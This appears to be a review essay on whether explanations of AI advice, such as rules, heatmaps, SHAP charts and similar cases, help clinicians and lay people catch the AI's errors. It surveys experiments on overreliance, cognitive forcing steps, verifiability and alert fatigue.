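Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used a simpler medical task to test rules shown alongside wrong advice. They asked people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to decide, with advice from a fictitious program, whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a rule giving the factor and cut-off behind the advice, and what would have led to the opposite advice. A third saw the advice with two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice.

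In a first experiment with 45 people, the advice was always right. Participants who were given rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. They also thought they understood the program better, but across all participants, ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their performance.

In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the advice was right two-thirds of the time. The researchers created the errors by shifting some of the program's cut-offs. For example, the correct rule was to take more insulin above 26 °C, but the program used 31 °C. Participants first decided 18 practice cases, learning after each whether they had been right, and then made 30 more decisions without feedback. The rules had a good chance to help, because they faithfully displayed the faulty cut-offs and people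 could learn the correct ones from the practice feedback.

People with rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who saw only the advice, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right. This suggests that the explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. If a is the share of right advice that people follow, and b the share of wrong advice, then with two possible answers:

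share of all advice followed = (2a + b) / 3

share of decisions correct = (2a + 1 − b) / 3

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2b − 1) / 3, which depends only on b, the share of wrong advice that people accept. So if following rises more than correct decisions do, people must be accepting more wrong advice. For instance, if following rose by 10 points and correct decisions by 2, acceptance of wrong advice would have risen by 12 points.

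The increase was barely significant with rules (p = 0.049) but much clearer with examples (p < 0.001). Each group had only 15 people, and van der Waa and colleagues got the result for rules after excluding one participant in that group who had followed just a third of the advice.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found no such increase in a larger experiment. They asked 300 lay people to judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third of them worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule. The rules were post hoc, produced by a method called anchors, which looks for a few conditions that are enough to determine the black box's answer, whatever the other facts about the person. An invented example is "more than three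 prior offences, therefore will reoffend".

Each participant judged 50 people and learned after every decision whether it was right. The AI predictions were right about 84% of the time for income and 69% for reoffending. Seeing the predictions improved participants' accuracy on income but not on reoffending, and adding a rule made no significant difference to either. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The rules did not significantly change how often they followed either kind.

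This null result is stronger evidence than most because participants saw many wrong predictions. Each group had 50 people, and the groups shown rules saw a total of roughly 400 wrong predictions about income and 770 about reoffending. Alufaisan and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a medium effect, so it could have missed a small one. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the rules. When asked about their strategy, only 34 of the 100 people who saw rules mentioned using the AI, although another 25 gave no usable answer. Four of those 100 were more accurate than the AI, compared with ten of the 100 who saw predictions without rules, but this difference could be due to chance.

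### Clinicians with a surrogate tree

Bergomi and colleagues tested a decision tree with clinicians, using the COVID-19 predictions described earlier. Five emergency doctors and five infectious disease specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each judged ten real patients. The model recommended either hospital or home care, and was wrong for five of the patients. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones.

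They saw three explanations together. One was the patient's path through an AraucanaXAI surrogate tree. Another came from a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that represents how likely different facts are to occur together. The third was a chart of SHAP scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to the black box's prediction.

A feature's SHAP score is its average effect across the orders in which features can be added, because the effect can depend on which features the model already has. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of needing hospital care when it has no information about them. It gives 60% if told only that CRP is high, 50% if told only that the patient is breathless, and 80% if told both. High CRP raises the prediction by 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 25. Breathlessness raises it by 10 points if it comes first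 and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to the full rise from 40% to 80%.

After seeing all the explanations, the clinicians agreed with the prediction 86% of the time on average, with individual rates from 70% to 100%. Ten clinicians judged ten cases each, so they accepted 86 of 100 predictions. Only 50 of the 100 were right, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They therefore caught at most 28% of the errors, and fewer if they rejected any right predictions.

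The explanations did not prevent overreliance, but it is unclear whether they reduced or increased it, because no group saw the predictions without explanations and the clinicians did not record their own decision first. The study also can't separate the effect of the tree from that of the other two explanations, because the clinicians saw all three before giving one answer. The five correct predictions always came before the incorrect ones. Bergomi and colleagues chose this order so that early errors would not make the clinicians distrust the system, but it also gave them reason to trust the system before its first mistake.

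Another limitation is that a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline cases, and agreeing with the model about them may have been defensible. Accepting the model's advice in such cases is less worrying than accepting it when it is plainly mistaken.

The clinicians usually preferred SHAP, although emergency doctors chose the tree as the best explanation in 36% of cases. One said it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that because the tree demands more effort, it might encourage critical thinking and reduce overreliance. Two clinicians who talked through their decisions aloud each spent an average of more than 30 seconds on a tree, compared with 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. Each still agreed with nine of the ten predictions, and so accepted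 at least four of the five wrong ones.

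## Why reviewers accept wrong advice, and experiments that change the review procedure

A clinician who finds a decision tree tiring to read can skip it and accept the advice. Whether people check an explanation may depend on how much work checking takes and how likely they are to find an error.

### Is it worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide, not always consciously, whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They accept the advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. On this account, many explanations have failed to reduce overreliance because using them is about as much work as doing the task alone.

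One way to write the calculation is

value of checking = p × d × L − c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check exposes, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check. In the invented example below, the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and each error that slips through costs the reviewer an hour of extra work later.

| Way of checking | Time per case | Errors exposed | Average time saved later | Net gain |
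|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the heatmap with the scan | 2 min | 20% | 1.2 min | −0.8 min |
| Compare the rule's measurements with the record | 1 min | 50% | 3.0 min | +2.0 min |
| Redo the case without the AI | 10 min | 90% | 5.4 min | −4.6 min |

Reviewers save time by checking the model's advice when they have the rule, but by accepting all of it when they have the heatmap. If the model improved and was wrong in only 1% of cases, checking the rule would save just 0.3 minutes for each minute spent, so it would no longer be worth the time. If each error instead wasted ten hours, all three checks would be worth the time, and redoing the case would be the most worthwhile. In a hospital, the clinician spends the time on checking but the patient bears most of the loss from an error, so a busy clinician may skip checks that are well worth it for the patient.

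Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 cells wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Tracing a highlighted line through a maze that size is much less work than solving it. Their overall accuracy also rose, so any additional rejections of right answers did not cancel the gain.

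Other participants saw the route as a written list of turns, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation, although the list contained the same information as the highlighting. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell in an experiment with 114 people when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

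The bonus result is good evidence that overreliance is at least partly a choice. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because anyone who followed a wrong route to the end would find the wall. When a medical diagnosis is wrong, its explanation rarely contains such an obvious flaw.

### Can the explanation prove the answer?

This difference is central to Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They compare the maze to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection.

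Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right. In one of their examples, a model wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the sentence praising the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so a reviewer can't judge the answer from the highlight alone. By contrast, a reviewer can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace.

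Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A justification that a model made up after answering would still be useful if it proved the answer correct. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model.

To support their theory, they list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with explanations outperformed both. In the 24 where it did not, they outperformed both only three times, and in those three comparisons, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence did so as well.

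The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. Of the five successes, four involved answering questions, one involved a maze, and none was medical. Success also required more than catching more errors, since reviewers could do that and still perform worse overall than a very accurate model.

The theory gives two reasons why most explanations fail. A model can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one, as in the misleading and confusing combinations in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment. A reviewer who realises that a bad reason doesn't make the answer wrong still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. A heatmap can cast doubt on a diagnosis of lung cancer if it highlights a patch outside the lungs, but it cannot confirm the diagnosis by highlighting the lung. And no explanation can verify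 in advance a prediction about whether a patient will survive the year.

Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong output is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would judge reliance by what the person could reasonably expect when deciding. By that standard, some of what experiments count as overreliance is sensible.

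Research on older decision aids also links overreliance to the difficulty of checking. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. Many researchers had assumed that the bias arises when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on users. However, few of the studies they reviewed tested for the bias against a control condition.

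Mental load is unlikely to fully explain why reviewers accept wrong advice. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. Harder tasks and interruptions did not make either mistake more common. Earlier attempts to help people verify such advice had little success, according to the paper.

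Reviewers may also misjudge how likely the advice is to be wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. This added confidence gives clinicians less reason to check the AI's answer.

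### Making people answer first, ask or wait

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. If so, a better explanation will not help unless something interrupts the habit. Such interruptions are called cognitive forcing functions, and some are already used in medicine, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

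Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 lay people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. It made mistakes when it failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate, so a careful participant could notice that this food was missing from the AI's list of ingredients.

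Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had one of three forcing steps: clicking to see the advice, giving their own answer first, or waiting 30 seconds. The table shows results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the others, given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation | With a forcing step |
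|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong: followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| Advice wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Advice right: chose the right ingredient | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps raised the error-detection rate from 36% to 52%, a larger improvement than most explanations have produced. However, when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who worked without any AI. They also seem to have rejected more correct advice, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result too. Over 100 questions, the forcing steps would produce nearly five more correct choices when the AI was wrong and nearly four fewer when it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

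The steps made people more suspicious of the advice and also somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, though they remained poor at it. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, as estimated from the rounded averages in the table.

Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the forcing steps worked by making people read the explanations. Giving an answer first could help even without an explanation. The three steps did not differ significantly. The benefit was clearest among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. In that group, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

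Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how long people took, but the waiting step alone added 30 seconds to every question. Answering first means doing the whole task unaided, so a hospital that required it would lose much of the time the AI might save. When the advice was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where the steps are likely to change the decision, but this requires a way to predict those cases.

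Explanations can sometimes slow people down even without a forcing step. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. The extra time could help them reconsider, but not when they have made the same mistake as the model, since they would then agree with it.

### Similar cases and rival diagnoses

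Another approach is to make the AI's answer easier to check without explaining how the model reached it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays of patients confirmed to have that condition. If the AI reports a collapsed lung, for example, the physician can compare the patient's X-ray with those of four confirmed cases.

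They tested it online with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each display, by choosing from 14 options. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and optional heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four similar cases | 69% | 27% |

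When the AI was wrong, the similar cases made no difference compared with the diagnosis alone. When it was right, they raised accuracy by five points, but the confidence intervals for all the displays with AI overlap heavily. Solomon and colleagues did not measure time, though comparing five X-rays presumably takes longer than reading a label.

They conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, but the figures are weak evidence for this. Physicians got only 24% of these X-rays right without the AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The same was true of the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment. A physician could also reject the AI's diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so the last column is not an error-detection rate.

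The method may also have shown physicians too little. Fok and Weld describe a task in which people must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. A highlighted route to one exit proves that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect people to do better when shown the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, four examples of a collapsed lung may show that the diagnosis is plausible, but the physician also needs to know whether another disease fits better.

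The AI could present evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending any of them. Fok and Weld suggest that this might stop people from settling on the first answer they see, because they would have to make the decision themselves. Reviewers would avoid wrong advice but lose the benefit of right advice, and they would probably take longer to decide.

Contrasting examples do not always help. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, people who saw one past situation for each kind of advice seem to have accepted more of the program's errors. But the program still made a recommendation, so the experiment did not test how people weigh the evidence without one.

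### How reliable is the model on cases like this?

A decision tree can also predict a model's mistakes. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) started with a black box that predicted with 80% accuracy whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They labelled each training case by whether the black box had got it right, then grew a tree to predict those labels. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, and the black box's local accuracy was the share of that group it had classified correctly.

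The researchers considered showing people the tree or the path through it, but thought this would overwhelm them. They showed only the number, described as the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals". The tree's predictions of whether the black box would err were correct only 66% of the time at best.

In the experiment, 272 lay people predicted incomes. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's predictions. Three more groups saw the predictions and either a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its local accuracy. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned after each whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight.

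Behzad and colleagues report that confidence and local accuracy both helped people judge when to follow the AI, that local accuracy helped slightly more, and that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney, Wang and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment but reports that stating the overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The later conclusion is easier to understand, because a figure that is the same for every case can't help anyone decide which outputs to reject.

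According to the 2026 article, local accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is puzzling if the study used the design described in 2025, in which the researchers chose cases so that local accuracy was above 80% whenever confidence was. In that design, both numbers were misleadingly high on four of the eight wrong predictions, so local accuracy could not have warned reviewers by being low. If it helped on those four, perhaps it was because it looked less impressive than the confidence score.

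The researchers had selected the other four wrong predictions so that they came with a low number. In practice, the benefit would depend on how many errors fall in groups where the model is known to be weak. Low numbers also appear beside right answers. In a group where the model is right 60% of the time, a reviewer who rejects every output will reject three right ones for every two wrong ones. The number is best used to decide which outputs to check more closely, though the extra checks take time.

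A general warning may also help. In the experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples as if they were clinicians. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some were told neither. The paper reports that warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. People did not need to understand the model to benefit from the warning, as with the note about unusual flats in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment.

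### When outcomes contradict the AI

Even without an explanation, reviewers might discover that a model is faulty by seeing how their cases turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive".

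For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

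| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug far more often to patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and believed it worked better for those patients. In the first, they estimated its effectiveness for the other patients almost perfectly, yet withheld it from 44% of them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

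The physicians' own choices may have hidden the first mistake. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The AI would therefore have seemed right to anyone who compared the two groups' overall recovery rates. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

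This cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. But physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients to notice that the drug was useless, and on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. By following the AI's labels, they therefore saw less evidence that the labels were wrong.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about Xu and colleagues' experiment, presents clinical expertise as a "firewall" against wrong advice. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments averaged more than ten years of experience, but they made the same mistakes as members of the public in an earlier version of the task. However, they had no symptoms, scans or medical histories, so they could not use much of their expertise.

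The earlier version did not attribute the labels to an AI, so any label from an apparent authority might have had the same effect. Vinas and colleagues included no group without labels and did not test an explanation or any other remedy. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them the AI was untested. This defence is stronger for the physicians' first few decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

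## Observation: where clinicians look, what they say and what happens on the ward

Researchers have tracked doctors' eyes, asked them to think aloud and surveyed them during real shifts to find out whether they read the explanation or ignored it, because a clinician's final decision does not show this. These methods rarely measure how often clinicians catch a model's errors, but they can help explain why adding an explanation often changes that rate so little.

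### Where intensive care doctors looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, they prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour. They then saw an AI's recommended doses on a large screen and could change their prescription. The researchers had made up the recommendations, which were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

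The screen also showed four explanations at once. The first described in words how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives. The second gave the predicted effect of the doses on the patient's risk of death. The third ranked the five most important measurements, and the last listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

The table gives averages. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

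| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |
| Gap between final and recommended fluid (ml per hour) | 171 | 155 |
| Gap between final and recommended vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe. They also looked at the explanations 25% more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all the extra attention to the recommendation itself. The study had so few doctors that it could easily have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations.

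Nagendran and colleagues report how far the final doses were from the AI's, but not how often the doctors followed unsafe advice. For the vasopressor, the final doses were more than seven times as far from the unsafe advice as from the safe advice, so on average the doctors did not adopt the dangerous doses. For fluid, the final doses were about as far from the unsafe advice as from the safe advice. Some doctors may have followed dangerous fluid advice, or the advice in those cases may have been dangerous mainly because of its vasopressor dose. Before the doctors saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml per hour, so a doctor could end up close to the AI's dose by chance.

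For any given patient, the four explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not help a doctor tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. Nagendran and colleagues did this to avoid adding experimental conditions, and acknowledge it as a limitation. In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, by contrast, a poor explanation could be a sign that the answer was wrong. The eye-tracking study therefore shows that doctors noticed extreme doses, but not whether they would notice a warning sign in an explanation. They might also have been less suspicious of doses that were only slightly wrong.

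Afterwards, the doctors gave the explanations as a whole an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, so a high rating is weak evidence that a doctor used an explanation. They gave the past cases only 1.4, although they had looked at these more, relative to the space they took up, than at the other three types. The past cases contained the most text, so the doctors may have needed longer to read them.

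### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Eye-tracking cannot show what a doctor thinks of an explanation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four patients taken from hospital records. The treatment advice came from the AI Clinician, a real model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses that it estimates will reduce deaths the most. The researchers chose patients for whom its advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

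Each clinician treated one patient without the AI's advice. For the others, they saw the advice in words alone, with a chart of the five measurements that had most affected how the AI grouped the patient, or with a chart of alternative treatments. The clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with each of the three displays and 33% of the time without its advice. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone. The chart of measurements improved their opinion of the AI without clearly affecting how often they followed it, though with only 24 decisions per display, the study could not have detected a small effect.

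From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took part of the advice, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

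Half of the clinicians negotiated, following some parts of the advice and changing or rejecting others. A doctor might give the recommended fluid now but postpone the vasopressor for two hours. An error-detection rate cannot capture this because it counts each output as either accepted or rejected. Nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, so the study also cannot show whether the clinicians rejected the right parts of the advice.

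In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the usual sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one clinician reported "rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". But the researchers cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help, so the AI may have been right.

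Five clinicians, mostly the more experienced ones, judged the AI against their own practice. One suggested checking how often the AI matched the clinician's own past decisions. An AI that passed this test would also repeat that clinician's mistakes, and its explanations would probably look sensible to the same clinician reviewing them.

The clinicians could also misunderstand what an explanation covered. One rejected the AI's advice after asking why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would call for fluids instead of a vasopressor. The chart showed only how the AI had grouped the patient, not why it recommended one treatment for that group. The explanation was incomplete, but that was not evidence that the treatment was wrong.

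### When an explanation matches what clinicians already believe

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 15 cardiovascular staff in Germany (twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist). The staff discussed a prototype that predicts worsening heart failure from seven blood values. They saw the same prediction for one patient with three explanations: a SHAP chart of how much each value had contributed, a table of counterfactuals (hypothetical changes to the blood values that would change the prediction) and an anchors rule with two conditions.

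Ten of the 15 participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical view, compared with eight for the counterfactuals and four for the rule. Twelve ranked the chart first and ten ranked the rule last. One cardiologist was pleased that the chart gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, because they would have guessed the same. The rule also used familiar measurements, but ten participants found it too simple or thought it added little to what they knew. They seem to have wanted an explanation that fitted their beliefs but had enough detail to be interesting.

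Participants noticed implausible details. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 in the hypothetical cases (counterfactuals) would be "incompatible with life". The same cardiologist warned that a table showing lower risk with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an unnecessary blood transfusion. But six participants first mistook the hypothetical cases for measurements taken over time. The interviews covered only one prediction, so they cannot show whether noticing an implausible detail would help someone reject a wrong prediction.

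Comparing an explanation with medical knowledge can expose a shortcut, such as the ruler beside the mole, but not a mistake that the clinician and the model share. It can also lead a clinician to reject a correct answer if the model relies on a useful sign that doctors do not know about. Psychologists call the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs "confirmation bias".

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes a study that tested for this bias by asking 23 participants whether to admit fictional cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. They judged five patients with a model's recommendation and risk score, then five others with an explanation as well. In each set, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home. The model estimated only how severe the COVID-19 was and didn't account for other dangers, such as the effects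 of recent chemotherapy.

The researchers report that explanations were associated with confirmation bias and more overreliance in some participants, but also that they reduced automation bias. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and each display came with only one wrong recommendation. The two wrong recommendations concerned different patients, so one error may have been easier to spot regardless of the display. The explanation listed the features that had contributed to the score, but it couldn't list a danger that wasn't included in the model. To catch the error from the explanation, a participant had to notice that chemotherapy was missing from the list.

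### A heatmap in two emergency departments

Few researchers have studied explanations during real clinical work. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found only four clinical deployments among 51 studies of medical imaging. The original paper on one of these deployments does not support their claim that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

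*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* describes an AI system that Carlile, Hurt and colleagues made available in two emergency departments in Southern California in spring 2020. The system coloured chest X-rays to show where pneumonia was likely. Over about a month, the researchers asked 24 senior physicians and 21 residents for their impressions and collected responses about 202 X-rays. They did not record diagnoses before and after the physicians saw the colours, so they could not measure how many diagnoses changed.

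In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), physicians said that the system had contributed to their decisions. They could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision | Responses |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Which tests to order | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The count of six responses out of 202 suggests that the system rarely affected a final diagnosis. But physicians may have been influenced without realising it, and those who liked new technology may have been more willing to answer.

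The coloured maps showed the network's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each point in the image. They were therefore the model's output, and the advice itself, rather than a post-hoc explanation of a separate diagnosis, which is what Grad-CAM provides.

Several physicians said that the map had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive, or had revealed faint signs they had missed. In these cases, the AI helped physicians catch their own errors. Carlile and colleagues did not study whether physicians caught the AI's errors, and their survey did not ask how physicians responded to wrong markings. The model probably made many errors, since in earlier testing it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the X-rays without the abnormality (specificity 72.6%).

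Ud Din and colleagues also mention a deployment across three centres in which explainable AI significantly improved diagnosis, but they do not report whether clinicians caught more of the model's errors.

### When most alerts are false

Software on the ward often interrupts clinicians with advice. Prescribing programs, for example, use fixed rules to warn about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. These alerts can show the exact rule that triggered them, so the explanation is perfectly faithful. Doctors still override many of them. An override can be a sensible response to a false alert or a dangerous response to a true one, so a high override rate alone does not prove underreliance.

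Frequent false positives make underreliance likely. In an invented example, 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are deteriorating. The software detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Deteriorating | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 |

Of the 114 alerts, 16 are true. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 86% of the time but would ignore all 16 patients the software had correctly identified. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so its users had a similar reason to stop paying attention. In most of the imaging experiments, by contrast, the advice was usually right, so reviewers had a reason to accept it.

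Good explanations could help the nurse dismiss false alerts. Suppose they let the nurse correctly dismiss 70 of the 98 false alerts and none of the true ones. Of the remaining 44 alerts, 36% would be true, up from 14% of the original 114. But at a minute per explanation, checking all 114 would take almost two hours. The nurse might also find it easier to dismiss an alert without looking at the patient if its reason was familiar from many earlier false alerts.

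Hospitals can instead raise the level of risk that triggers an alert. Haas and colleagues' prototype alerts the cardiologist when risk is above 67% by default, and the cardiologist can adjust this threshold to limit alarm fatigue, in which staff get so many alerts that they stop responding. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but also leaves more deteriorating patients without an alert.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that clinicians accepted two sepsis warning systems partly because they could easily ignore them. Such systems are less disruptive, but clinicians can also dismiss them more easily when they are right. Sepsis early-warning systems have generally not changed treatment or patients' outcomes, according to their review of earlier work.

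### Time pressure and liability

Clinicians in these studies noticed that explanations take time. Seven of Haas and colleagues' 15 participants complained that the counterfactuals took too much time, and one said that physicians with many patients need to decide quickly. The clinicians who thought aloud in Bergomi and colleagues' study spent longer on a decision tree than on a SHAP chart. In the sepsis study, even clinicians who ignored the AI sometimes lost time working out what it meant.

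Legal risk may also affect whether clinicians reject an AI's advice. Nagendran and colleagues did not examine excessive distrust of AI, partly because doctors who reject its advice usually return to standard care, which the researchers considered less risky, at least legally. But more recent research, which tested legal scenarios on mock juries (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Trump admin unveils Medicare Advantage overhaul*), suggests that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Mock juries do not establish how real courts will decide, but doctors may change their behaviour simply because they expect to lose.

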